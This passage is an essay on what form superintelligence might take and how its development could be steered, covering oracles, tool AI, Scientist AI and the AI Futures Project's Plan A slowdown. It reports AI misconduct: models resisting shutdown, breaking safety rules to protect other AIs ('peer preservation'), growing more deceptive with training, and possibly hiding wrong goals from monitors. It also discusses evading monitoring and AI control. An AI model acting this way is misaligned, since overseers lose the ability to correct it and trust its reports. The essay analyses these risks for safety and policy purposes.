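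Many people would find refusing superintelligence easier to accept if it meant giving up less. When the Future of Life Institute published its call for a prohibition, Aguirre said that many people want powerful AI tools for science and medicine, as SpaceDaily reported, and contrasted these with AI designed to replace them. By Bostrom's formula, if medicine developed without superintelligence doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, and risk fell by 10% a year, people should wait to launch until the risk was down to 10%, rather than 19%. If such medicine brought the full 1,400 years, superintelligence would add nothing to life expectancy, and no risk would be worth taking to extend life. Bostrom points out that people might still want superintelligence because it would make their lives better, and he expects new treatments to spread slowly, since they need clinical trials.

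Narrower AI would do less to address Borretti's main worry. A thousand narrow systems could together do every job, leaving people as economically useless as a single superintelligence would. To prevent that, a ban would also have to forbid a great deal of ordinary automation, and people would have to give up many of the benefits that were supposed to make it tolerable to forgo superintelligence.

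## Which forms of superintelligence could be chosen, and would the choice hold?

Anyone willing to accept some kind of superintelligence has to decide what it should be made of, how much it may do without asking, and whose orders it should follow. These decisions affect one another. For example, a developer could design a machine learning system that only answers questions, but an emulated brain would have wishes of its own from the start.

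### What could it be made of?

Nearly all the money is going into machine learning. Developers train a large network to predict human-generated data, tune it in several stages, and then freeze it. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement among researchers that this method can't produce even an AI with the general abilities of a median human. A frozen model doesn't keep learning from its work, can consider only a limited amount of material at once, and still struggles to make good decisions in environments that respond to its actions. Developers may also run out of high-quality human text later this decade. But if they overcame these problems, they might not need a smarter design to go further. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence.

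Emulations would share some of the advantages of machine learning systems because they would run on the same hardware. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's estimates that electronic components can work ten million times as fast as neurons and exchange signals about two million times as fast.

Scientists can't yet scan a human brain in enough detail to emulate it. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out information a simulation would need, such as how each connection changes with experience.

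Some people hope that emulations would be safer than other AI because they would be more familiar, would inherit human values, and might bring slower change. *Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading group, summarises Bostrom's doubts about each of these reasons. Emulations would become less familiar once people modified them. Copying a person's values might require a finer scan than copying their useful skills, and people's values are often not very nice. Slower change would give people more time to respond, but would also make several rival powers more likely to emerge, which Bostrom thought was bad.

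He also worried that, on the way to emulation, researchers who only partly understood the brain could use its methods to build an AI that wasn't a copy of anyone and had no human values. Even if emulations came first, people would probably still face a second transition, to AI. The emulations might make that transition safer, since they would be closer to the new AI in speed and ability than ordinary people are.

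Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI has a 20% risk of catastrophe and that emulations have a 5% risk. Starting with emulations is then safer only if they reduce the risk from the later AI to below 1 − 0.80/0.95, or about 16%. But if half of all attempts at emulation first produced a brain-inspired AI with a 30% risk, the emulations that did arrive would have to reduce the later risk to about 5%. These numbers are invented, but the case for emulation depends a lot on whether neuroscientists could avoid producing brain-inspired AI first.

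Genetic enhancement still needs a safe way to edit embryos and better knowledge of which genes to change. Its attraction is that it would produce people, who would have ordinary childhoods and legal rights. For the same reason, nobody could own them or decide whom they served. They also couldn't be copied or run faster, so if anyone was allowed to build superintelligent machines, enhanced people would probably not keep up for long.

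Finally, people and machines could organise themselves much better than any existing institution does. Genewein and colleagues imagine a machine executive that could talk to every employee, so that a company would need fewer layers of management. Nobody yet knows how much this would help. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimated that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation. If he is right, better organisation could bring enormous gains without smarter minds. A graphene researcher replied that the easy discoveries had run out. He had done one of his field's simple experiments himself, and each of his later ones was much harder. If that is the cause, better organisation would help much less.

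### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted machine designs by how much they do. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad goals. Asked about malaria, an oracle might describe a vaccine, while a genie would manufacture it. A sovereign with a mandate to improve human health might start on malaria without anyone mentioning it.

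An oracle looks safest because it needs no access to the world beyond a channel for its answers. People can also check some answers easily. If an oracle gives the factors of a very large number, anyone can multiply them together. But the answers to most important questions can't be checked so easily. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the blogger Gwern Branwen, lists several of Bostrom's worries about oracles. If developers reward an oracle for correct answers, it might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or make the world more predictable. Its concept of staying inside its box could shift as it learned more. Even an oracle that worked perfectly would give its owner immense power, which the owner might misuse.

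In the early 2010s, the charity researcher Holden Karnofsky proposed a similar design that he called tool AI, which assists when asked and doesn't pursue goals of its own over time. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. An agent could do the same calculation but would then drive the car. Since programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, Karnofsky thought they could make a very powerful AI stop after the calculation.

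One objection is that users see only a summary of the calculation. If the summary leaves out a serious drawback, they may approve a plan they would have rejected, and they will probably check less carefully as they come to trust the tool. *Tools want to become agents* raises another difficulty. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan for achieving a goal with their resources. Their most valuable resource is probably the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to let it act on its own. This could happen even if the tool has no goals of its own, as long as it answers the question well and the user takes its advice.

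### Services instead of a single mind

Oracles, genies and sovereigns are all single systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed replacing the single system with a large collection of services, each of which performs a task such as translating documents or designing bridges. Some services would develop new ones. If a city wanted help with its bus routes, a development service would produce a system for planning them, and people would test it before using it. The collection as a whole would be generally intelligent, because it could acquire any skill people asked for. AI research also consists of tasks, so the collection could speed it up without any system rewriting itself.

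Drexler also distinguishes learning from competence. A finished translation system can be better than any human translator without learning anything more while it works, so people can use exactly the system they tested. Several independently built systems can check one another's work, and Drexler thinks people could easily disrupt any collusion between them.

He has a related suggestion for making advice less manipulative. Suppose an AI advises patients, and let a stand for a possible treatment. A patient's expected health is the sum, over all the treatments, of

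P(patient chooses a | advice) × E(health | a)

If developers reward the AI for its patients' health, it can raise its score through the first factor by learning to push people towards the treatment it ranks highest. If they reward it only for estimating the second factor accurately, it gains nothing by pushing people. It can then list each treatment's costs, benefits and risks, and leave the choice to the patient. Drexler accepts that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

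Since 2019, the industry has developed somewhat differently than Drexler proposed. Companies now usually adapt one very general model to many jobs, so the system that translates a contract may also know how to write computer viruses. Drexler's approach can still work if each copy has a limited job, but people can no longer assume that the copy knows nothing beyond that job.

Services might also combine into something that behaves like an agent. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a fully automated corporation could have aims that none of its parts had, and that such groups might emerge from a market in AI services without anyone designing them. Drexler himself warned that advanced services could make dangerous agents easier to build. Somebody would therefore have to monitor what people assembled from the services, even if each service was harmless.

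### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the most capable part of an AI system should not be an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. One component would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer was to be true. People could use the Scientist AI for research, including research on how to build a superintelligence safely. It could also act as a guardrail, estimating the chance that an AI agent's next action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

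Bengio thinks current training methods give AI unwanted goals in two ways. A model that learns to continue human text may also learn human drives such as self-preservation, and a model rewarded for pleasing people may learn to influence them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a proposal for avoiding both.

They would address the first problem by rewriting the training data. If a website claims that a drug cures migraines, the data would record only that a certain author made this claim on a certain date. Whether the drug works would be a hidden variable, and the model, which they call the Predictor, would have to estimate its probability from all the evidence. It would learn to explain what people say instead of imitating them. To address the second problem, developers would train the Predictor on a fixed set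 of data and never reward it for the effects of its answers, so they couldn't even choose between two versions by checking which one did better after release.

The guardrail withholds an answer if giving it, rather than staying silent, would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold α. The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose α is 0.5. An answer that raises the chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 0.2% increases the log-odds by about 0.69, so the guardrail blocks it. An answer that raises the chance from 1% to 1.5% increases them by only about 0.41, so the guardrail allows it, even though it adds five times as much risk. Developers would therefore need to set the threshold carefully and might need a different one for each kind of harm.

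Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones that fit the data equally well, and C is how many times training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because a major disaster would require the Predictor to underestimate the danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards such errors.

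The argument depends on whether R and C are small. If ten errors were needed and each independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all ten would be 10⁻²⁰. But the errors might share a cause, such as a hidden goal that the network had developed, which could produce all ten. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal would still need to produce just the right pattern of errors, and that nothing in training would favour it. That is plausible, but their paper does not measure R or C in a trained model.

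Their result also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or the safety of any agent built around the Predictor. In *AI Safety* (2026), an agentic program proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor estimates what would happen if the patch were installed. A safe system would still need other checks because Scientist AI is only one part of it. The proposal remains largely theoretical. The 2026 paper lists what a program for rewriting the data would have to do, but does not provide one.

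If the theory is right, Scientist AI's training has a single best solution, the honest one, and a developer with more compute should get closer to it. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with current models, which became more deceptive with more training in some experiments. A company would then have the same reason to spend money on compute whether it wanted a more capable Scientist AI or a safer one.

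### Avoiding a combination of three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre says the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chess program is very intelligent but narrow. A self-driving car is autonomous but only drives. A chatbot has broad knowledge and considerable ability, but a person usually decides what to do with its answers. Aguirre doesn't specify a design, but he wants to stop anyone from building systems that have all three properties at or above the level of the most capable humans, and would develop powerful tools instead.

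The three properties aren't equally easy to withhold. A general model can become an agent if someone writes a fairly short program that lets it run commands, shows it the results and asks it what to do next. So customers who buy a highly intelligent general model as a tool can make it autonomous themselves. Making a chess program general would mean starting again with different training. Limits on generality would therefore probably last longer, but they would mean giving up more, because a narrow system could not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, while an extremely capable general system without autonomy still could.

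People must also decide whom a system should obey. Aguirre describes a range from loyal systems, which do what their user wants, to sovereign ones, which follow their own principles and try to serve humanity in general. Systems in between would obey most orders but refuse to break the law or harm others. (Bostrom uses "sovereign" differently, to describe how freely a system acts.) Aguirre expects loyal systems to be more predictable, but a loyal superintelligence would help a dictator as readily as anyone else. A sovereign one might refuse, but people would have to trust its judgement and might be unable to correct its mistakes.

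### Why tools may turn into agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which Gwern wrote mostly in the late 2010s, mainly argues that agents will outcompete tools in two ways. They will be more useful, because customers want a job done, not just advice about it, and more intelligent, because the ability to act helps a system learn.

The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a process limits how much anyone can gain by speeding up the rest. Suppose a human check takes up a share h of the time a job needs, and a machine speeds up everything else s times. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

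1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

If a human check takes 10% of the time a job takes now, and a machine does the rest ten times as fast as the people it replaced, the whole job goes 5.3 times as fast as before. Without the check, it would go 11 times as fast, about twice the speed of the supervised version. If the machine is 100 times as fast, the unsupervised version is 12 times as fast as the supervised one. So as machines get faster, keeping a person involved slows the job by a larger factor.

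People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", players could consult computers during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. A company whose people no longer added anything useful would have no reason to keep a human in charge except for appearances or the law.

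Barnett and colleagues make much the same argument by comparing a vacuum cleaner, which someone has to push, with a thousand robots that clean on their own. They concede that AI will assist workers for a while, but only because it isn't yet good enough to replace them. Their example assumes that the robots are reliable and cheap, and that nobody minds having them in the house. If one robot in a thousand flooded the kitchen every day, many people might still prefer the vacuum cleaner.

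Gwern also argues that agents can become more intelligent than passive systems, because an agent can look for the data it most needs, while a passive system has to learn from whatever data people give it. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, first learned to predict the moves in human games and reached professional level. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that human players had never reached. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so with enough data the best agent should be at least as good as the best passive system.

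One can accept much of this without giving up on tools. AlphaGo acted only within a game, and most of Gwern's other examples involve actions inside a computer, such as choosing which pictures to study or how long to think about them. A system could do all of that without being able to send an email. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a Scientist AI could use its probability estimates to design informative experiments, which people could then approve. Gwern's argument is stronger for skills that can only be learned in the world, such as running a company, because a simulation may be a poor substitute.

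### How far developers have already moved

The largest developers have chosen agents. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading companies were increasingly focused on systems that could plan and act across almost every task people do. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says companies build agents because agents make business sense and users want them.

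The use of training compute has shifted in the same direction. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, the later stages of training have begun to use at least as much compute as the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict human data. In these later stages, a model often tries different approaches to artificial tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. Gwern's argument looked rather weak for several years because language models gained most of their abilities from passively predicting text, but developers now seem to get a larger share of their improvements by training models to act.

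The results are impressive, at least in programming. The achievements Genewein and colleagues list from 2026 include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. In another, an AI autonomously found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux that could give an ordinary user control of a computer, confirmed them and drafted repairs. But programming suits agents unusually well, because a computer can test whether the code works. These successes are weaker evidence about jobs such as managing a school, where mistakes may take years to show.

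Agents have also behaved in ways that customers presumably don't want. *AI Safety* discusses "peer preservation", in which a model breaks safety rules to protect another AI, and Bengio and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which models resisted being shut down before they had finished a task. Companies have sold agents despite these problems, which could mean that agents' advantages are overwhelming, as Barnett and colleagues would say. But companies have also had to pay for very little of the harm that agents might do, and competition between tools and agents might go differently if they had to pay for it.

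### Rules, liability and customers

Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them would never go away. For example, autopilots do most of the flying on large passenger jets, but regulators still require two pilots. Airlines comply because their competitors are under the same rule and pilots' wages are a modest part of the ticket price. Passengers may also prefer having two pilots. Removing the pilots would benefit airlines, but not nearly enough to make the rule collapse.

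In financial trading, by contrast, programs act alone, because high-speed trading would be impossible if a person had to approve each trade. In 2012 faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Regulators fined the firm because its automatic limits on orders were inadequate, but they didn't ask for a person to approve each order. Rules can evidently keep people in control where supervision adds little delay or expense, but where it adds a great deal, they are more likely to limit what the agents may do.

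Liability, which makes developers pay for harm, works in a similar way. Suppose an agent would save a company $2 million a year compared with a supervised tool, but has a 1% yearly chance of causing $500 million of damage. If the company has to pay for all the damage, its expected cost is $5 million a year, so the tool is more profitable. But if the company owns only $100 million, that is the most it can lose, so its expected cost falls to $1 million a year and the agent is more profitable. Compulsory insurance could correct this for ordinary accidents, but not for a catastrophe larger than any insurer could cover, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

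Customers don't always want the most autonomous product either. Drexler thinks competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. A bank may need software that spots fraud within milliseconds, but it can take a month to decide whether to open branches in Brazil. By Amdahl's law, people could keep many important decisions with little loss of speed, as long as those decisions were rare. Keeping them becomes harder if rivals also make strategic decisions much faster, as armies might during a war.

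An automated overseer could avoid some of these drawbacks. If a Scientist AI checked every action of an agent and added 10% to the computing bill, the agent would still be almost as fast and cheap as an unsupervised one. Such a design seems much more likely to survive competition than a rule that a person must approve every action. But by making agents acceptable, it would probably lead people to build more of them and give them more to do. If the overseer had a flaw, the damage could then be greater than if people had distrusted agents and used them sparingly.

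### How one reactor design won

A safer form might also lose because another came first. The economist Robin Cowan examined such a case in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990). Engineers in the 1950s considered many kinds of reactor, which differed in how they carried heat away and slowed neutrons. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. The US Navy chose them for its submarines because they were compact and could be ready soon. The government then adapted a naval design for its first large civilian power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

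General Electric and Westinghouse had learned about light-water reactors from their naval work. In the 1960s they sold power stations at fixed prices that turned out to be well below cost, which brought them more orders and experience. American loans and fuel helped spread the design to Europe, and France gave up its own gas-cooled reactors in 1969. Many engineers thought other designs were technically better, but by the time these were ready for the market, light water had too great a lead, and it still dominates.

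Economists call this lock-in. To see how it grows, suppose again that the cost of a reactor falls by 20% each time the total number built doubles. The first reactor of the leading design costs 100, and the first of a rival design costs 80, so the rival is cheaper at any equal level of experience. If companies have already built ten of the leading design, the latest costs about 48. To match that, somebody would have to build five of the rival, at an extra cost of about 61, not much more than the price of one reactor. If companies have built a thousand of the leading design, the latest costs about 11. To match that, somebody would have to build 500 of the rival, at an extra cost of about 2,500. The subsidy needed is about forty times larger, even though the rival's advantage at equal experience is the same.

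Light water may not have been the wrong choice. Canada's heavy-water reactors worked well, but Britain's gas-cooled ones had long delays. Dungeness B, begun in 1965, didn't supply electricity until 1983. Nobody knows how good the other designs would have become with as much money and experience as light water received. Lock-in makes such a mistake hard to detect, because people stop collecting the evidence that would reveal it.

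Programming has played a role in AI somewhat like that of the Navy's submarines in nuclear power. Companies developed agents early on for software developers, including their own staff. What suits developers may not suit a hospital or a government. Yet the resulting agents now have the most money, training data and experienced engineers behind them, and businesses are beginning to organise their work around them.

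Lock-in should be weaker for AI than for reactors in some respects. A power station lasts for decades, while companies replace their AI models every few months. A new design can also reuse much of today's technology. Scientist AI would use neural networks and run on the same kinds of chips as current models, though its developers would have to produce a new kind of training data. Emulation would start much further behind, because more experience with language models does little to improve brain scanning. Helping Scientist AI catch up is therefore much easier than making emulations come first, but both are easier now than they will be in ten years.

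Even a successful choice might not last. An oracle that can answer almost any scientific question could probably explain how to build a sovereign. To preserve the choice, its owner would have to decide never to ask for that explanation, and so would anyone who inherited the oracle or stole a copy.

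## How could a development path be planned and followed?

The owner of a safe oracle gains little if somebody else has already built a dangerous agent, so choosing a form of superintelligence usually also means influencing the order in which technologies arrive. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed a general policy of this kind, differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He thought bans would usually fail, but that governments and funders could still change when a technology arrived, for example by trying to have vaccines and disease sensors ready before new biological weapons.

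When Bostrom applied his own principle to superintelligence in 2002, he wanted it to come early, because people would have to face its dangers eventually and it could help protect them from dangerous nanotechnology. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Using the principle to decide which technology to slow therefore requires a forecast of which dangers are greatest and which inventions would help with the others.

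In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) distinguished three ways in which one technology can reduce the danger from another. A safety technology, such as a training method that made AI more honest, changes the dangerous technology itself. A defensive technology limits the harm, as better air filters would if somebody used AI to design a virus. A substitute provides similar benefits at less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal and Scientist AI might if it replaced AI agents. They argue that differential technology development can help even after a harmful technology has spread. One coauthor, Dafoe, has doubted that people can often steer technology, but they claim only that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and change its timing.

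Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, warned in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that if technology makes attack easier than defence, people may need a strong central authority to protect them, and that authority can abuse its power. He therefore favours "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, speeding up technologies that let people protect themselves without anyone being in charge. His examples include cleaner indoor air and more secure software. These would help against people who misuse today's AI, but much less against a superintelligence that found weaknesses faster than people could fix them. In 2025 Buterin added that, if weaker measures proved inadequate, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two.

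Nielsen argues that public opposition can reduce a technology's commercial potential, which suggests that customers and voters also influence how fast it develops. Rules can also create demand for protective technology. In 1970 American law required carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust fumes by about 90%, and by the 1975 model year most new American cars had catalytic converters.

### Knowledge that serves protection and harm

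Differential development is difficult mainly because the same knowledge often serves both protection and harm. Suppose a dangerous technology would arrive in 10 years and protection against it in 14, leaving people exposed for four years. A research programme that brought protection forward by three years and the danger by one would cut that to two years. If it brought both forward by three years, people would be exposed for just as long and have three years less to prepare.

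One example from AI research is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In 2017, Christiano and other researchers, several of them concerned with safety, showed that the technique could teach an AI goals that programmers can't easily write down. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT, whose success intensified the race between AI companies. The technique does make models follow instructions better, so it is hard to say whether it has reduced the danger overall.

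Some work favours protection more clearly. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo encourages hardware engineers to develop devices that could verify compliance with an agreement on AI. Such devices do little to make AI more capable. When the same knowledge can be used for protection or harm, people may still be able to control who uses it first. An AI that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair its systems or a thief break into them, so its developer could give it to defenders some months before anyone else.

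### Six levers

Six main policy tools can change the order or pace of development: research funding, liability, standards, licensing, compute allocation and treaties. They are listed from least to most able to restrain a developer who doesn't want to cooperate.

Grants can pay for alignment research that companies neglect, but they don't restrict what anyone does. Liability makes harm expensive for a company, but only up to the value of what it owns. Standards require precautions, such as tests before release, but regulators often learn of a breach only after it has happened. Licensing makes a developer wait for permission, as a drug company must before it sells a new medicine. An AI model could be dangerous inside the laboratory before it is released, so the law might have to require a licence to train it, not just to release it.

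Controls on compute allocation restrict what developers can do even if they find ways round the other rules. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), the AI Futures Project suggested in August 2026 that American developers might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety work that outsiders can inspect, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. It also suggested letting companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

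Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that cutting the share of compute spent on AI research from about half to about 10% would significantly slow the race. Under Cotra's square-root rule for research output, a fivefold cut in compute with the same labour would reduce output to about 45% of its previous level. But AI systems that do research run on the same chips, so the cut could also reduce labour. If labour also fell fivefold, output would fall to 20% of its previous level.

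A treaty can apply any of these rules to rivals as well. Scher and colleagues would use one to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. A treaty is the strongest option because a company can't escape it by moving abroad, but it still needs something like licensing or compute limits within each country. It is also the hardest to obtain and to correct, since changing a bad rule may require the consent of a rival that benefits from it.

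### Plan A from 2027 to 2029

The most detailed proposal for using these levers together is Plan A, the slowdown that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends and presents as a story. The group thinks many policies stop looking plausible when someone tries to describe step by step how they would succeed. It does not claim that Plan A is likely, and it has kept revising the scenario since July, so published accounts differ on some figures. Hamamoto follows the early October version.

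In the story, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, but it changes little. In 2028, the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget, and AI becomes the biggest issue in the presidential election. Politics, rather than a single disaster, leads to the deal. After several alarming new models, the American government concludes that it can't control AI while the race continues. In 2029, a new president declares that the race must end and proposes to China that the two countries set up a joint system of regulation.

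China accepts because its leaders, like the Americans, fear unemployment, social disorder and uncontrollable AI. They also fear what the United States might do to China if it built superintelligence first. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander adds that China would be losing the race, so an enforced tie would be better for it.

The first controls are crude. Companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (hardware equal to 10,000 H100 chips, worth about $100 million) declare them, as do the suppliers. Within a year, the authorities also account for every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. All new training stops. Existing models keep running in data centres fitted with devices that check for new training. By the end of 2029, each country is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute, and most of the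 world has joined what the scenario calls the Consortium.

There may be less time than the scenario assumes. In it, without intervention, companies would fully automate AI research in 2030. Kokotajlo now gives even odds that they will do so by the end of 2028, and several of his colleagues expect an AI able to replace a research staff in 2027. If these forecasts are right, a president who took office in 2029 might begin negotiating after the intelligence explosion had started. The group has since suggested beginning with American regulation and inviting China to match it. It reasons that Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models, so slowing American development would slow Chinese development too. This is more hopeful than Scher and colleagues' estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause, though slower rivals could still catch up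 eventually.

### Plan A from 2030 to 2040

In 2030 research resumes under four principles: buy time, make research transparent, spread AI widely, and keep progress reversible. Developers must publish their models' designs, training methods and alignment techniques, but customers' conversations stay private. Rival laboratories and outside auditors can then look for unsafe methods and for hidden loyalties, such as a model trained to favour its maker. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* suggests in its subtitle that people could find out which methods are frightening and stop using them.

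The Consortium also prefers developers to improve their models through bigger training runs rather than better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm once it is widely known. The Consortium raises the permitted capability level in steps, for all countries at once. In 2032 American output grows by about 50% in a year. Robots and AI chips multiply so quickly that governments cap their production, at four times the previous year's stock, and confine the most automated industry to monitored zones. Companies pay for permits, and the money funds a "citizen's dividend" for every American adult. By 2034 the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents.

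In 2035, when AI matches or surpasses the best human experts in every field, the Consortium stops increasing its capability. The pause doesn't depend on these systems being fully aligned. Developers keep them in guarded data centres with connections so slow that sending out a copy of a model would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Researchers first try to get honest, useful work from the confined systems, then assign huge numbers of them to alignment. Kokotajlo imagines a billion such AIs, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, which would do 100 billion years of human-speed research every year.

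In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, and people begin to trust AIs in 2039. In 2040, people hand over so many institutions and so much equipment to AIs that they could no longer shut everything down. A careful expansion towards superintelligence begins the same year. In Alexander's account, AIs would have the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear missiles, while elected and other leaders would still make ordinary policy.

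Axios reported that the group thinks people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it. The plan itself is slightly more open to preventing it, because the pause would continue for as long as alignment remained unsolved. Alexander says that once trusted AIs were in charge of managing the worst dangers, people should wait until 2100 if the AIs thought that necessary. The story ends in 2040 because it has to end at some point, and that year shouldn't be treated as a deadline.

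### How destroying compute would deter defection

By 2034, a government that broke the deal would have far more chips to race with than in 2029. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the world's compute when the deal begins, the total at that point is about 280 million. The 2034 figure of 60 billion is more than 200 times as many. At the recent tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, that increase equals about 2.3 years of progress, and it would be available at once.

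The group's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country builds its new data centres where its rival could most easily seize them, so China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys them first so that America can't use them. In Mongolia the roles are reversed. Another version gives each country switches that can disable the other's chips. Both sides then return to roughly the compute they had in 2029, and neither homeland is attacked. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes this as a version of MAIM, the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed. This version is less dangerous than bombing Nevada or Shandong, and the parties can agree in advance on what would trigger it.

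In the scenario, AIs and robots do about 85% of all labour by 2035, measured by value, and more than 99% of the chips are new. A government that broke the deal would therefore lose those chips and wreck its own economy. This strengthens the deterrent, but it also means that a false alarm could be ruinous, and it makes it harder to believe that anyone would carry out the threat over an uncertain or minor violation.

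The destruction would also have to be almost complete. Suppose each country had 100 units of compute before the deal and 20,000 by 2034. If both lose all their new compute, each is back to 100. If one saves 5% of its new compute and the other saves none, the first has 1,095 units and the second has 100. An arrangement that worked 95% of the time for each building could therefore leave one side with about 11 times as much compute as the other.

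Davidson makes the fullest criticism of this part of the plan in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He points out that the harm the extra chips would do if the deal failed depends on how dangerous the race would have been without the plan. If an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster would change little. But if the risk of extinction were 10%, and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the chips accumulated under Plan A might cause the explosion the plan was meant to prevent.

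Destroying chips would also leave the software intact. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* notes that companies would have to publish new algorithms even when the Consortium judged them too dangerous to use, so a defector could adopt all the banned techniques almost at once. As more countries and companies caught up with the leaders, more of them would be able to start a dangerous race. Two governments threatening each other's data centres in Canada and Mongolia wouldn't deter a third that kept its chips at home. The Consortium would need similar arrangements for every large holder of chips, or to keep most holders small, which conflicts with its aim of spreading AI widely.

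### Covert projects and hidden conduct

A state might cheat in secret instead. In the scenario, investigators can't trace about 1% of compute sales, mostly because smugglers kept no records. They later find half of that from satellite images, and offer money and legal amnesty for the remaining 0.5%. Alexander's figure is more cautious, with 98.5% of chips located and 1.5% missing. With 280 million H100-equivalents in the world, the missing chips would amount to 1.4 million in the scenario and 4.2 million by Alexander's figure. MIRI's inspectors would be trying to find clusters thousands of times smaller than that.

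Plan A can tolerate hidden chips because it relies partly on outgrowing them. By 2034, 1.4 million hidden H100-equivalents would be about 0.002% of the world's total, and legal AIs would far outnumber any secret ones. One of the group's members has estimated that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute the leading laboratories had before the deal, and about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. The same member thought an open breakdown was much more likely, with about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken by then. If the two risks were independent, the chance of avoiding both would be about 45%.

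The 10% is a rough estimate. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The estimate also assumes that a secret project couldn't make much use of the legal AIs. These AIs would be excellent researchers, so a government could try to divide a forbidden project into innocent-looking questions for them. Monitors would have to notice the pattern without reading everybody's private conversations.

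Knowing where every chip is also wouldn't reveal what an AI intends. Kokotajlo himself worries about failures that become obvious only after it is too late to correct them, because a capable AI with the wrong goals might realise this and hide it. One critic of the scenario expects millions of genius-level agents to escape political control however closely anyone watches them. The plan would have AIs of different origins watch one another, so that one would report what another concealed. But if every company publishes its methods, they may come to train their AIs in much the same way, and the watchers could share the flaws of the systems they watch. To keep the AIs different, the Consortium might have to pay some developers to use methods that seemed second best.

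### Pace, form and power

The 2029 halt in training, the rising limit on capability, and the long pause from 2035 all affect how fast AI develops. Those measures alone would not determine what kind of AI eventually arrived or who owned it. The plan also influences AI's form by keeping it within the human range of ability for years, having researchers train it for honesty, and requiring developers to publish their systems' values. If everything went well, researchers might replace today's models with a kind of AI with properties they could prove mathematically.

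Publishing research affects who holds power more than how fast AI develops. It lets dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so no single owner controls the best AI. That makes it harder for a chief executive or president to use AI to seize power. Buterin wants defences that don't depend on anyone in charge for a similar reason. The dividend gives citizens an income after their labour has lost its value, but Borretti would object that it doesn't give them a way to make a government keep paying.

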